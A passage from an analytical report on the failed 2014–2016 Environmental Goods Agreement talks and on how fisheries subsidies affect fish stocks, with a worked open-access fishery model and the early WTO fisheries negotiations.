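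The legal terms were also undemanding. APEC's commitments are voluntary, and this one allowed for each economy's "economic circumstances". It covered only applied tariffs, and bound tariffs on the listed goods averaged 12 per cent, so governments had plenty of room to reverse their cuts later.

Sixteen of the 21 economies had tariffs to cut, because they charged more than 5 per cent on at least one code. Four charged that much on more than half the codes. The highest tariff was 35 per cent, on a code that includes solar water heaters. The sums at stake for American exporters were modest, although *APEC List of Environmental Goods*, published by the American trade negotiators' office (USTR), calls the result historic. USTR put American environmental exports to the region that faced tariffs above 5 per cent at just over $1 billion. APEC's members traded $206 billion of goods under the listed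 codes with one another in 2011, although this figure includes many ordinary products.

How fully the APEC economies complied is harder to establish. Every economy published an implementation plan, according to the shipping news service PortCalls, but these plans are the governments' own accounts. In January 2016, after the deadline, APEC officials were still preparing to discuss progress. A government that had limited its commitment to a narrow ex-out of a tariff code could also keep its promise while charging the old tariff on most of the trade under that code.

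### What lower tariffs would change

Removing a small tariff has a small effect. A 2.9 per cent duty raises the price of a pump from $100 at the border to $102.90, so abolishing the duty makes the pump 2.8 per cent cheaper if the seller passes on the whole saving. On the same assumption, cutting a 35 per cent duty to 5 per cent would make a water heater 22 per cent cheaper. The environmental case for a tariff deal therefore rests mainly on the few high tariffs, which governments most want to keep.

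Asian Trade Centre's *The Devilishly Hard Job of Defining an Environmental Good* (2023) explains that governments keep even tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent as bargaining chips, although these probably cost more to collect than they bring in.

Trade in these products was growing quickly before APEC cut any tariffs. World trade under the 54 codes more than tripled between 2002 and 2011, to $546 billion, growing by 15.5 per cent a year compared with 11.5 per cent for other goods. APEC's analysts attribute this growth to the search for efficiency, higher oil prices, environmental regulation and the growing role of emerging economies in supply chains, and do not list tariff cuts as a cause.

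Other barriers may matter more than tariffs. Ratna and colleagues converted the 480 nominated products into 699 six-digit codes and matched them with the health, safety and technical rules that nine large economies had notified to the WTO. They found at least one type of rule in 70 per cent of cases, with Japan highest at 87 per cent and South Africa lowest at 29 per cent. These figures overstate the obstacle, because a safety standard for boilers does not necessarily keep foreign boilers out, and governments often describe the affected products too vaguely for an exact match. Still, having to redesign or retest a machine for each market may be a much bigger obstacle for an exporter than a 3 per cent tariff.

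Estimating the effect on emissions also requires working out how these imports change the way countries produce and use energy. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2023), in *The potential impact of environmental goods trade liberalization on trade and emissions*, combine statistical estimates with a model of the world economy. They project that freer trade would lower emissions by making it cheaper to import energy-saving products and the parts and equipment for renewable power.

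Both effects depend on who buys the extra imports. A cheaper solar panel cuts emissions if it replaces electricity from coal, but a cheaper gas turbine may raise them if it replaces a wind farm. If the old estimate for centrifuges still held and new buyers resembled existing ones, nine in ten of the extra machines would go to dairies, laboratories and other ordinary customers. These machines would count in full towards the gain in trade but do little or nothing for the environment.

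## The Environmental Goods Agreement talks and their collapse, 2014–2016

With the talks among all WTO members stuck, 14 members announced at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 24 January 2014 that they would work towards "global free trade in environmental goods". The 14 were the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Costa Rica, Norway and Switzerland. Their plan, set out in USTR's *Joint Statement Regarding Trade in Environmental Goods* (2014), closely followed the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) of 1996. They would start from the 54 codes on the APEC list, add more products, and abolish the tariffs on an MFN basis once a critical mass of members had signed up.

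Negotiations on the Environmental Goods Agreement (EGA) opened in Geneva on 8 July 2014. According to USTR's *United States and WTO Partners Announce Launch of Negotiations* (2014), the 14 participants accounted for 86 per cent of trade in environmental goods, which was worth nearly $1 trillion a year, though such figures depend on which products are counted. The law firm Akin Gump's *Group of WTO Members Launches Negotiations to Liberalize Trade in Environmental Goods* (2014) notes the absence of Brazil, India and Indonesia, which were all trying to build up renewable-energy industries. Israel, Turkey, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined later, bringing the total to 18. The WTO counted these participants as 46 members because the European Union and each of its then 28 member states had separate memberships.

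### How the list shrank to 304 products

The participants settled on product categories at their second round, as tralac's *Environmental Goods trade talks move forward* reports, and began nominating products early in 2015. It isn't clear how many they nominated. *Environmental Goods Agreement*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with unnamed experts and negotiators, puts the list at 411 products at its largest. But de Melo and Vijil (2014), in *The Critical Mass Approach to Achieve a Deal on Green Goods*, discussed a set of 411 products in August 2014, before the nominations began, so the number may come from an older list.

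By August 2016 the chair of the talks, Andrew Martin of Australia, had a draft list of 304 tariff lines. It kept all 54 of APEC's codes and added others, including lithium-ion batteries. It also covered fishing nets with devices that let sea turtles escape, the equipment at the centre of the old shrimp dispute. The United States itself was charging a tariff of almost 9 per cent on these nets.

At the WTO's Nairobi conference in December 2015, other negotiators completed the ITA expansion, but the EGA participants reported only "considerable progress and a high degree of convergence", according to a statement quoted by IISD (2015). Conexión INTAL (2016) describes a disagreement at the time over whether to revise even the APEC list. According to tralac, China objected that APEC's members had agreed to cut applied tariffs to 5 per cent, whereas many EGA participants wanted zero. The objection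 is reasonable, because a government may agree to list a product if a 5 per cent tariff still gives its manufacturers some protection, but refuse if the tariff has to be eliminated.

### Phase-outs, thresholds and a way back

In March 2016 the United States and China proposed rival timetables for cutting tariffs, which Inside U.S. Trade's *Leaked EGA Documents Reveal Differing U.S., China Tariff Phaseout Offers* later made public. The American proposal copied the ITA expansion and would have removed most tariffs immediately or within three years. A participant could spread the cuts over five years for at most 15 per cent of its tariff lines, and over seven years for at most 5 per cent. China wanted the five- and seven-year periods to cover 40 per cent of the products. These figures come from a CSIS study, which describes the American caps differently in another passage. China also wanted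 developing participants to be able to keep tariffs of up to 5 per cent on up to 5 per cent of the products. Only China, Costa Rica and Turkey would have qualified.

The seven-year schedule called for eight equal tariff cuts, the first on the day the agreement took effect. A 35 per cent tariff on a water heater would fall to about 31 per cent that day, 17.5 per cent three years later, and zero after seven years. Manufacturers would have considerable time to adapt, so for the few products with high tariffs, the timetable mattered about as much as the product list.

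The participants also had not settled how much trade the deal needed to cover, and drafts contained both 80 and 90 per cent. China favoured 90 and wanted to count imports as well as exports. CSIS believes this would have forced India to join, presumably because India accounts for a larger share of imports of these goods than of exports. China also proposed a "snapback" that would let participants restore their old tariffs if their share of world trade in the products fell below 70 per cent and a non-participant had at least 3 per cent.

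If India had stayed out of the agreement, it could have built up its solar industry behind a tariff and still sold panels duty-free to every participant. If enough outsiders had done the same and pushed the participants' share down to 69 per cent, the snapback would have let China end their duty-free access. China could also have ended it for German and Japanese firms that had done nothing wrong, and that risk would have made it harder for firms to decide where to build factories. CSIS nonetheless recommends that the United States accept a snapback in any future talks, as a concession to China.

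China held the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2016 and wanted a success, which American negotiators used to press for a deadline. In early September the G20's leaders promised to redouble efforts to finish by the end of the year. On 30 August, according to Third World Economics, the ambassadors from the negotiating group had told negotiators to work on the final list of goods and the phase-out periods. So two of the largest questions were still open three months before ministers were due to sign.

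### The weekend of 3–4 December 2016

The eighteenth round ran from Monday 28 November to Friday 2 December, and ministers took over on Saturday. Michael Froman, the US Trade Representative, and Cecilia Malmström, the EU's trade commissioner, chaired the meeting. China sent Wang Shouwen, a vice minister, rather than his superior.

Chicken Farmers of Canada's *Ministers Fail to Reach Agreement on EGA, Cite Good Progress* (2016), a newsletter for Canadian farmers, describes the remaining gaps. China had asked to include about 30 products, including refrigerators and energy-saving vacuum cleaners, and to remove eight that the United States cared about. It also wanted to include bicycles, which the European Union refused. Canada was promoting wood products that the United States found awkward.

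Wang gave his account in an interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which China Daily published as *China makes positive contributions to WTO negotiation on environmental products* (2016). He said Martin had circulated a list just before the ministers met, and that it failed because it did not balance the participants' interests. On Sunday morning Froman and Malmström offered another, which also failed. China then produced a third "within two hours" to break the impasse.

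Western officials described the same morning differently. An anonymous senior negotiator told the Associated Press that China's list arrived at 11 a.m., when others had already agreed on many points (*US, China, EU couldn't agree on what "environmental goods" should get lower*, The Christian Science Monitor). Trade officials quoted in Raja's *No deal at EGA talks, no date for resumption either* said the list had 231 products, while the co-chairs had expanded their own. CSIS reports that China had removed gas turbines, certain electric motors, gas controls and solar panel parts. "They took away many of our priorities," Malmström told reporters (Business Recorder, 2016).

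Nobody accepted the Chinese list as a basis for further work, and the organizers cancelled the press conference. In USTR's *Statement of Ambassador Michael Froman and Commissioner Cecilia Malmstrom* (2016), the co-chairs said only that participants would return to their capitals "to consider next steps". The US ambassador to the WTO, more bluntly, regretted that "not all participants were ready to contribute to success". Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's Director-General, asked everyone to be flexible.

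The two sides agree on the order of events but disagree about how close the co-chairs' list was to acceptance, and neither is neutral on that question. Malmström said most countries thought they could live with the list, while Wang spoke of huge differences. Turkey's economy minister, who criticized China for presenting its own list "in the last seconds", also mentioned a quarrel over lumber between Canada and New Zealand on one side and Japan and Taiwan on the other. This suggests China was not the only government the co-chairs still had to satisfy.

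### Did China sink the deal?

Most Western accounts blame China for the collapse. Inside U.S. Trade's *Key lawmaker, EU and industry all blame China for torpedoing EGA deal* (2016), published within three days of the collapse, collects several examples. WITA's *Resurrecting the Environmental Goods Agreement* reports that the other countries thought China had decided against an agreement and made demands designed to prevent one.

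The timing of the list supports this view, and so does the choice of products to remove, since the United States was very unlikely to sign without its turbines. But China's wishes were not new. The European Parliament's *Ympäristöhyödykesopimus (keskustelu)* (2016), a debate record cited here under its Finnish title, shows that on 22 November, twelve days before the collapse, a Spanish member complained that one of the participants was proposing vacuum cleaners and refrigerators. Only the complete alternative list came late, and ministers had no time to examine it. This was bad negotiating, but China may have demanded too much near the deadline without wanting the talks to fail.

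China's motive is also unclear. WITA calls its decision "a mystery" and thinks China would probably have been one of the biggest winners from the agreement. One estimate in the CSIS study is that the agreement would have raised China's exports of environmental goods by $27 billion. Chade (2016) notes that the meeting took place a week before 11 December, when China expected the other members to start treating it as a market economy, a status that makes anti-dumping duties harder to impose. He offers no evidence of a link beyond the dates.

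A less sinister explanation is that China was asked to do more than the others. Rich participants had little left to cut. The group's average tariff on the products was 1.5 per cent, according to de Melo and Solleder's *The EGA Negotiations*, whereas China still charged 35 per cent on some water heaters. In an assessment, the Canadian government predicted that Canada's imports would barely change and its exports would grow, particularly to China. Chinese negotiators therefore had reason to question what China would get in return.

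### Bicycles

They wanted the agreement to cover bicycles, among other goods. Everyone CSIS interviewed immediately named bicycles as the main reason the talks failed. A bicycle is more plausibly an environmental good than a gas turbine is, and the European Union's refusal to include bicycles made its talk of saving the climate harder to believe. In the parliamentary debate, the Swedish member Christofer Fjellner complained that 22 of the Union's 28 governments were fighting to keep their bicycle tariffs.

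Europe's bicycle industry employs about 90,000 people in some 800 small and medium-sized firms. Since 1993 the EU has protected it from Chinese competition with an anti-dumping duty, an extra charge on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices. The duty on Chinese bicycles was 30.6 per cent at first and 48.5 per cent by 2019. The EGA would have left anti-dumping duties in place. In economic terms, the ordinary bicycle tariff was therefore an odd issue to lose the agreement over, because abolishing it would have helped Taiwanese or Vietnamese exporters at once, but Chinese bicycles would still have faced the larger barrier.

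Malmström thought so too. She told Reuters that bicycles had become "totemic" for China and nobody else (*European Union and China Stumble on Bicycle Imports, Environmental Products*, Fortune, 2016). An EU negotiator later told CSIS that the EU might have given way, at least on parts such as tyres and chains, if China had moved on other issues. If so, the EU was saving a concession for the end of the talks and never got to use it, and it deserves some blame for that. But conceding on bicycles would not have put gas turbines back on China's list or settled the argument about lumber.

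### A list without a definition

The participants judged products one at a time, with advice from UN agencies and customs officials, and never defined an environmental good. The results were uneven. An environmental group cited by CSIS found that only 16 of the nominated tariff lines would bring a clear net benefit, while about 11 per cent would be harmful. A Dutch member of the European Parliament asked how asbestos had got on to the list.

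China's list was about 70 products shorter and did no better, which suggests that length alone was not the problem. Cutting a product from a list also removes some exporter's reason for wanting the deal. Trade officials told Raja that some countries' priorities were other countries' red lines. De Melo and Solleder blame mercantilistic behaviour, economists' term for governments treating their own tariff cuts as concessions and other countries' cuts as gains. An agreed definition of environmental goods might have helped by letting a minister tell bicycle makers at home that a rule had decided which products were included. But it would have been just as hard to negotiate, because everyone could work out which products it would let in.

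### The absent and the departing

India's absence did not by itself stop anyone from signing, since the group was large enough to pass an 80 per cent threshold without it. But it made China harder to satisfy, because India could stay out and still benefit from the tariff cuts, as its Export-Import Bank had openly said. China's 90 per cent threshold and its snapback were attempts to deal with this problem, and the other participants had no agreed response to them. In accounts of the last weekend, however, the ministers were arguing about products, and there is no sign that they got as far as discussing the threshold.

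Donald Trump's election on 8 November, between the seventeenth and eighteenth rounds, is a popular explanation for the collapse. CSIS's sources give contradictory accounts of how it affected China. Some think China raised its demands because the Obama administration was in a hurry, which implies that China wanted a deal on better terms. Others think China wrecked the talks because it did not want to negotiate the whole agreement again with Trump.

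Either is possible, but the disputes predated the election. China had objected to zero tariffs in 2015 and had tabled its slow phase-outs in March 2016. The Europeans also did not behave as if the deal was doomed. Malmström told the European Parliament on 22 November that, from what she heard, the incoming administration did not oppose it. The election mattered more afterwards. According to Reuters, any agreement needed countries with about 90 per cent of the trade, so it could not go ahead without the United States.

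### What the 1996 negotiators had

| | ITA, 1996–1997 | EGA, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Product list | In the declaration the ministers signed | Still in dispute after 18 rounds |
| Identifying products | Mostly by existing customs headings | Many codes mixed environmental and ordinary uses |
| Share of trade | Over 80% at the start, over 92% by 1997 | 86% at the start |
| Threshold | About 90% | 80% or 90%, undecided |
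| Phase-out | Four equal cuts, complete by 2000 | Up to seven years, terms disputed |
| Industry | Many firms both imported and exported the goods | Exporters of one product, protected makers of another |

EGA participants accounted for a larger share of trade at its launch than ITA participants did in Singapore, so a lack of participants can't explain the different outcomes. The last row of the table probably matters most. In 1996 a computer maker could tell its government to accept the whole list, but nobody was in that position in 2016. A European bicycle firm had no use for duty-free gas turbines, and an American turbine maker did not care about bicycles, so each lobbied for its own tariff line and the governments had to trade one off against the other.

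The expected gains were also small. One estimate in the CSIS study is that the agreement would have added $24 billion in trade, or about 2 per cent of the trade it covered. That was too little to justify a fight with 22 governments over bicycles. Some ministers also wanted the deal to help the climate, but they had few allies among environmental groups, which distrust trade agreements in general.

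None of this made failure certain. The ITA expansion had also stalled several times, as tralac recalls, before its participants finished it in 2015.

### Attempts to restart the talks

The EGA talks never officially ended. According to *EGA participants call for stalled talks to resume again* (Raja, 2017), all but five of the participants spoke at a WTO committee meeting in June 2017, and most wanted to resume. Japan, Korea and Switzerland said they were ready or hoped to start early. The United States stayed silent. China asked that the outcome reflect the principle from the climate talks that richer countries should do more, so it evidently still wanted easier terms for developing participants.

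Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, disliked tariff cuts that would benefit countries outside the agreement without their making cuts of their own, and the talks did not resume. In 2021, under President Joe Biden, separate groups of Republicans and Democrats in Congress called for a restart. Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, promised to consult interested parties. CSIS's *Beyond Bicycles* describes a resolution from Representatives Suzan DelBene and Kevin Brady that also asked her office to relaunch the negotiations.

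CSIS proposed restarting the talks with about 30 products chosen for their effect on greenhouse gases, leaving out bicycles, lithium-ion batteries and solar-panel components. This would avoid the worst disputes but exclude some of the goods that matter most. CSIS concedes in the same study that an agreement without solar panels would face questions about its credibility. Many of the experts it interviewed doubted that new talks were feasible.

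They appear to have been right so far, since there is no sign that the participants had resumed tariff negotiations by late 2026. Environmental goods have instead become one topic in the Trade and Environmental Sustainability Structured Discussions, a wider WTO forum. Thailand became the forum's 79th co-sponsor at a meeting in October 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members deepen discussions on key sustainability topics and potential MC14 outcomes* (2025). Members at that meeting held technical discussions on environmental goods and services for sustainable agriculture.

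## How subsidies affect fish stocks

The fisheries talks began from the idea that when a government makes fishing cheaper, more boats go out and fewer fish are left in the sea. Economists broadly accept this for waters without catch limits, but they disagree more about how much subsidies matter where catches are limited.

The latest two-yearly review by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), published in June 2026, classes 37.6 per cent of the 2,665 stocks it covers as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). This means, roughly, that they have shrunk too far to produce their largest sustainable catch. The sustainable share fell from 64.5 per cent in 2021 to 62.4 per cent in 2023, as Ozturhan (2026) reports in *Habitat loss, pollution, climate change among top threats to world fisheries*. Part of the fall comes from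 new methods and newly added stocks, according to Wyke (2026) in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, a commentary for the Marine Stewardship Council, a seafood certifier. Large stocks tend to be in better shape than small ones, so sustainable stocks supplied a higher share of the catch that the FAO assessed, at 72.6 per cent.

### A fishery that anyone can enter

Economists usually explain the effect of a subsidy with the Gordon–Schaefer model, named after an economist and a biologist who worked on fisheries in the 1950s.

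The biological half of the model describes how fish reproduce. A stock of X tonnes grows each year by rX(1 − X/K), where K is the largest stock the waters can support and r is the proportional growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or when the waters are nearly full, and fastest when the stock is half of K. The catch is qEX, where E is the number of days vessels spend fishing and q is the share of the stock one vessel catches in a day. The stock is stable when the catch equals the growth.

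If a day's fishing catches a fraction q of a stock of X tonnes, and fish sell for p dollars a tonne, the day brings in pqX dollars and costs c dollars. Under open access, where nobody limits who fishes or how much, owners keep sending out boats as long as a day earns more than it costs. Each extra boat leaves fewer fish for the others, so boats stop entering when pqX falls to c, which leaves a stock of c/(pq). A subsidy of s dollars a day lowers the stock to (c − s)/(pq).

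In an invented fishery, the waters can support at most 100,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock's intrinsic growth rate is 0.5 a year. Fish sell for $2,000 a tonne. A vessel costs $2,000 a day to run and catches 0.002% of the stock each day. The stock settles at 50,000 tonnes, where each vessel catches one tonne a day and just covers its costs. At that size, the stock grows by 12,500 tonnes a year, which the fleet catches in 12,500 vessel-days.

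Now the government pays owners $400 for each day at sea. The 40-cent diesel refund described earlier would be worth that much to a boat that burns 1,000 litres a day. At first every day yields a $400 profit, so more boats go out. They catch more than the stock can replace, and it shrinks to 40,000 tonnes, where a day's catch is worth only $1,600. At that size, it grows by 12,000 tonnes a year, and the fleet needs 15,000 vessel-days to catch that amount.

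The owners end up making no profit. They spend $30 million a year to catch $24 million of fish, and the $6 million subsidy from taxpayers covers the difference. The catch is also smaller than it would be without the subsidy.

A subsidy can increase the catch if the stock is lightly fished. If a day at sea cost $3,000, the unsubsidized stock would settle at 75,000 tonnes and the catch at 9,375. The same $400 subsidy would reduce the stock to 65,000 tonnes but raise the catch to 11,375. A government that subsidizes a new fleet may therefore see the catch rise for a while, which makes it harder to notice when the payments have begun to do harm.

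### What a catch limit changes

Suppose the government instead limits the catch to 10,500 tonnes a year and enforces the limit. The stock recovers to 70,000 tonnes, where growth equals the permitted catch. Each vessel now catches 1.4 tonnes a day, worth $2,800, so the fleet needs only 7,500 vessel-days and makes a profit of $800 on each. If the government then adds the subsidy, the profit rises to $1,200 per vessel-day, but the catch stays at 10,500 tonnes.

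| Invented fishery | Stock (tonnes) | Vessel-days a year | Catch (tonnes a year) | Owners' profit | Cost of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 50,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 | none | none |
| Open access, $400 subsidy | 40,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 | none | $6 million |
| Catch limit | 70,000 | 7,500 | 10,500 | $6 million | none |
| Catch limit, $400 subsidy | 70,000 | 7,500 | 10,500 | $9 million | $3 million |

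With a binding limit, the subsidy simply moves $3 million from taxpayers to boat owners. But it makes the limit harder to enforce, because an owner who fishes an extra day illegally now gains $1,200 instead of $800. It also gives the industry more to gain from lobbying for a higher limit.

### How much governments pay

*Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* (Sumaila, Mallory and colleagues, 2019) gives the most widely quoted estimate of fisheries subsidies worldwide, $35.4 billion in 2018. It classes $22.2 billion of this as "capacity-enhancing", which campaigners usually call "harmful". China, the European Union, the United States and South Korea were among the largest subsidizers. *The Global Fisheries Subsidies Divide Between Small- and Large-Scale Fisheries* (Schuhbauer, Skerritt and colleagues) reports that small-scale fishing received only 19 per cent of the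 total.

Capacity-enhancing subsidies, such as cheap fuel and grants for new boats, lower the cost of fishing or raise the income from it. Researchers who use this category call spending on research, conservation and fisheries management beneficial, and a payment ambiguous if its effect depends on the details. Income support for fishers, for instance, might help them leave the industry or keep them in it. These labels describe types of payment, and nobody has measured what each payment does to a stock, so a fuel rebate counts as harmful even under a strictly enforced catch limit.

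The total is also partly guesswork, since many governments don't publish what they pay. Researchers fill the gaps using data from countries with similar economies. For example, if those countries typically spend 5 per cent of the value of their catch on fuel support, a country that lands $200 million of fish is estimated to spend $10 million. This method is reasonable for estimating a world total, but it provides only weak evidence of what any one government spends.

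The OECD's estimate is much lower. Its 2025 fisheries review, summarized in the OECD's *Government support for fisheries should be redirected* (2025), found that the 41 countries and territories it covers provided about $10 billion a year in 2020–22, just over 10 per cent of the value of their landings. These economies account for 79 per cent of global fish production, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Governments must tackle overfishing with smarter subsidies, OECD warns*, so the missing countries can't account for most of the gap.

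Definitions probably explain more of the difference. The OECD (2022) deals separately with support that is not specific to fishing, such as energy policies that also benefit other industries, so the $10 billion may leave out a diesel tax exemption that trawler owners share with farmers. The OECD also relies mainly on government figures, whereas Sumaila and colleagues add estimates for what governments don't disclose.

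The OECD uses the word "harmful" more carefully than most campaigners do. It finds that 65 per cent of the support risks encouraging unsustainable fishing if management is ineffective, a condition that news reports tend to omit. The OECD also reports a marked reduction since 2010 in the riskiest policies, including fuel subsidies. By contrast, the Nereus Program's *Major countries continue to pour in funds for global fisheries subsidies*, a summary of the 2019 estimate, finds that total spending may have stopped growing but that fuel's share of it has risen.

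More recently, Koplow and Steenblik estimated fisheries subsidies at $55 billion in 2023, a figure quoted in *The costs of subsidies and externalities of economic activities driving nature decline*. Different researchers produced the 2018 total, so the two figures do not show that spending rose by $20 billion.

### What reform might achieve

*SubsidyExplorer* (Millage, Saccomanno and colleagues, 2022) applies a more elaborate version of the textbook model to the whole world so that WTO negotiators can compare proposals. It treats all marine fish as a single stock and uses 2018 satellite tracking data to measure how much 70,586 industrial vessels fished. It divides each country's subsidies among its vessels in proportion to how much they fished.

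Each vessel in the model has a score for how well governments manage the waters where it fishes, and vessels in the lower half are treated as fishing in open-access waters. These vessels fish much less when they lose money, while those in better-managed waters barely respond. Vessels that keep their subsidies may fish more as stocks recover or fish prices rise, which offsets part of the gain.

| Subsidies removed | Change in the world's fish biomass by 2050 |
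|---|---|
| For illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing | 0.005% on average |
| For fishing overfished stocks | 0.34% to 1.82% |
| For overcapacity and overfishing | 0.34% to 8.11% |
| All capacity-enhancing subsidies | 12.49% |

The tiny effect found for IUU fishing is partly due to a lack of data. The researchers could identify offenders only from the blacklists of regional fisheries bodies, which named fewer than 175 of the world's 2.8 million motorized fishing vessels. A rule that also relied on governments' own findings could have a larger effect.

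The estimated gain for overfished stocks depends heavily on how "overfished" is defined. The model's figure of 1.82 per cent covers only formally assessed stocks and is based on defining a stock as overfished if it is below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. Including rougher estimates for unassessed stocks raises the gain to 5.76 per cent. If a stock must instead be below 80 per cent of that size, the gains fall to 0.44 and 2.37 per cent. At 40,000 tonnes, the subsidized stock in the invented fishery would count as overfished under the broader definition but fall just outside the narrower one.

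Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ending Harmful Subsidies Could Increase Amount of Fish in the Ocean* (2021) publicized the 12.5 per cent figure during the negotiations. Pew, an American charity that campaigned for an agreement, had paid for the model. Pew described the gain as 35 million tonnes of fish, four times what North America ate in 2017. That tonnage is the increase in fish left in the sea. The annual catch would rise by about 3 million tonnes, or 3.49 per cent, and only if every government ended every capacity-enhancing subsidy, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

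The model also assumes that profits drive fishing, so its results aren't evidence that they do. Its value is in ranking the proposals, and the ranking reflects poorly on the 2022 Agreement, which concentrates on IUU fishing and overfished stocks and leaves most subsidies that contribute to overcapacity to the second phase.

Sala, Mayorga and colleagues (2018), in *The economics of fishing the high seas*, identified at least 3,620 vessels that fished the high seas in 2016 and estimated their costs from their size, engines and routes. The high-seas catch sold for $7.6 billion in 2014 and cost between $6.2 billion and $8.0 billion to land. Before subsidies, the industry made between a loss of $364 million and a profit of $1.4 billion. Governments gave it $4.2 billion in subsidies. Japan's subsidies were more than four times its fleet's estimated profit.

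The study's best-known finding is that 54 per cent of high-seas fishing grounds would be unprofitable without subsidies, but this figure also assumes that owners pay higher wages. With higher wages and subsidies still in place, 30 per cent of the area would be unprofitable, so removing the subsidies accounts for the other 24 percentage points. Not all fishing in the unprofitable grounds would necessarily stop, because if some boats left, the rest would catch more per day and might break even. The high seas also supply only about 6 per cent of the world's catch.

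*The Impact of Subsidies on the Ecological Sustainability and Future Profits from North Sea Fisheries* (Heymans, Mackinson and colleagues, 2011) uses an ecosystem model to study the effects of subsidies. The results suggest that subsidies made North Sea fishing less profitable between 1991 and 2003, even where revenue was high. The textbook model predicts this when boats compete for a shrinking stock.

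The form of a payment can matter as much as its size. Millage and colleagues weighted each type of subsidy using 2018 OECD research by Martini and Innes comparing how different payments affect fishing, incomes and stocks. Fuel support is particularly damaging because owners get more of it by fishing more. If the government in the invented fishery divided its $6 million equally among existing owners, whether or not they fished, a day at sea would still cost $2,000. The stock would therefore stay at 50,000 tonnes, and the owners would keep the money. This result depends on newcomers being unable to claim a share.

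### Is management the real problem?

Many fisheries scientists think governments should worry less about subsidies and more about catch limits. Manuel Barange, who heads the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries". Regional figures support his view. More than 90 per cent of stocks off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada are sustainably fished (UN News, 2025), compared with 45.7 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

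Tuna may be the best evidence that subsidies do not always deplete fish stocks. Many of the high-seas fleets that catch it receive large subsidies, but Wyke reports that just over 91 per cent of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, and credits the regional bodies that manage them.

In *Ambitious subsidy reform by the WTO presents opportunities for ocean health restoration*, Costello, Millage and colleagues (2020) accept that subsidies do little harm to well-managed stocks, but argue that the money goes disproportionately to fishing stocks that are not well managed. They mapped each country's capacity-enhancing subsidies onto the places where its industrial vessels fished, then compared the subsidy per unit of fishing with the pressure on stocks in each FAO region. Regions with more heavily subsidized fleets tended to have more overfishing.

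This is a correlation across a small number of very large regions, and the researchers say it does not establish cause. Governments might subsidize fleets because stocks are already failing. The eastern Indian Ocean probably looks more subsidized than it is because many vessels there carry no tracking device. The study, also funded by Pew, does not forecast how far stocks would recover. Even so, it weakens the idea that good management already protects most of the fish that subsidized fleets pursue.

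Better fisheries management is expensive. Tuna earns enough to pay for scientists and inspectors, but Barange said that doing the same for low-value stocks such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". Ending a fuel rebate, by contrast, saves money, and it also affects boats that fish far from home, often in the waters of poor countries that can't police them.

The evidence therefore supports both subsidy reform and catch limits, and suggests that subsidy reform brings the largest gains where catch limits are weakest. It also gives some support to exempting well-managed fisheries, as the draft second-phase rules would, though Costello and colleagues warn that such exemptions could become loopholes.

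Fishers would bear the cost first. If the government in the invented fishery withdrew its $400 subsidy, every boat would lose $400 a day until enough boats stopped fishing, and the fleet would eventually spend a sixth fewer days at sea. Costello and colleagues say a stock usually takes 5 to 20 years to recover, and suggest that governments use the subsidy money to support fishers' incomes in the meantime.

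## The fisheries subsidies negotiations, 2001–2022

The fisheries talks began with one clause in the declaration that launched the Doha Round in November 2001. Ministers promised to "clarify and improve" the WTO's rules on fisheries subsidies, taking into account how much fishing matters to developing countries. They gave negotiators until 1 January 2005 to finish, but did not commit to banning any subsidies.

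A group of governments known as the Friends of Fish had pushed for the clause. Guglya's *Could the WTO Save the Oceans?* lists Iceland, New Zealand, the United States, Australia, Chile, Peru and Norway as members. In 1999 the group had got a stronger version, aimed at subsidies that cause overfishing, into a draft for the ministerial conference in Seattle, but the conference collapsed for unrelated reasons.

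Japan led the opposition. It argued that the real cause of overfishing was poor management, which "brings over-capacity even without subsidies" (quoted in ASIL's *Ongoing WTO Negotiations on Fisheries Subsidies*), so there was no need for special rules on fish. Japan had a point about waters where governments enforce catch limits, but that supports exempting well-managed fisheries more than it supports having no rule.

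In 2003 the United States suggested sorting subsidies by colour, according to Lee and Reinert (2025), in *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*. Governments would have to stop paying "red light" subsidies, those that lead to overcapacity or overfishing. "Amber light" subsidies would be presumed harmful unless the government paying them could show otherwise.

Members then divided over how to write a ban. The Friends of Fish mostly favoured what negotiators called a top-down approach, which would prohibit nearly all subsidies to fishing fleets and then list exceptions. Japan, Korea and Taiwan preferred a bottom-up approach, which would ban a short list of subsidies and allow everything else. A top-down rule would ban a new kind of subsidy that nobody foresaw during the talks, such as a grant for fish-finding drones, while a bottom-up rule would allow it. Norway observed in a compromise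 proposal that the two approaches might differ less in practice once members had agreed on the exceptions.

### Why ordinary subsidy law fitted badly

The SCM Agreement already let the Friends of Fish challenge subsidies that harmed their trade, but a complaining country usually has to show that subsidized goods undercut its producers on price or took sales from them.

Suppose two countries fish the same stock and one of them pays for its boats' fuel. The stock shrinks, and the other country's annual catch falls from 10,000 tonnes to 6,000. Its fishers can still sell every fish they land, perhaps at a higher price because fish is scarcer. The subsidized boats may sell their whole catch at home, where the other fleet doesn't sell. Because the subsidy does its harm by depleting the stock, a lawyer might find no evidence of that harm in market prices.

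The United States and seven other members made this argument in 2002. They added that fish products and the firms that sell them are so varied that it is hard even to identify the market a subsidy has distorted. Guglya suggests that these difficulties may explain why no government had challenged another's fishing subsidies before a WTO panel.

Some trade lawyers disagreed that fisheries were a special case. Lee and Reinert cite scholars who pointed out that the SCM Agreement had the same gaps in other industries. Two of these scholars, Grynberg and Rochester, also thought environmental rules would take the WTO beyond its competence. The WTO has no means of assessing fish stocks, so later drafts left decisions about the state of a stock to coastal states and regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs).

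### The 2007 text

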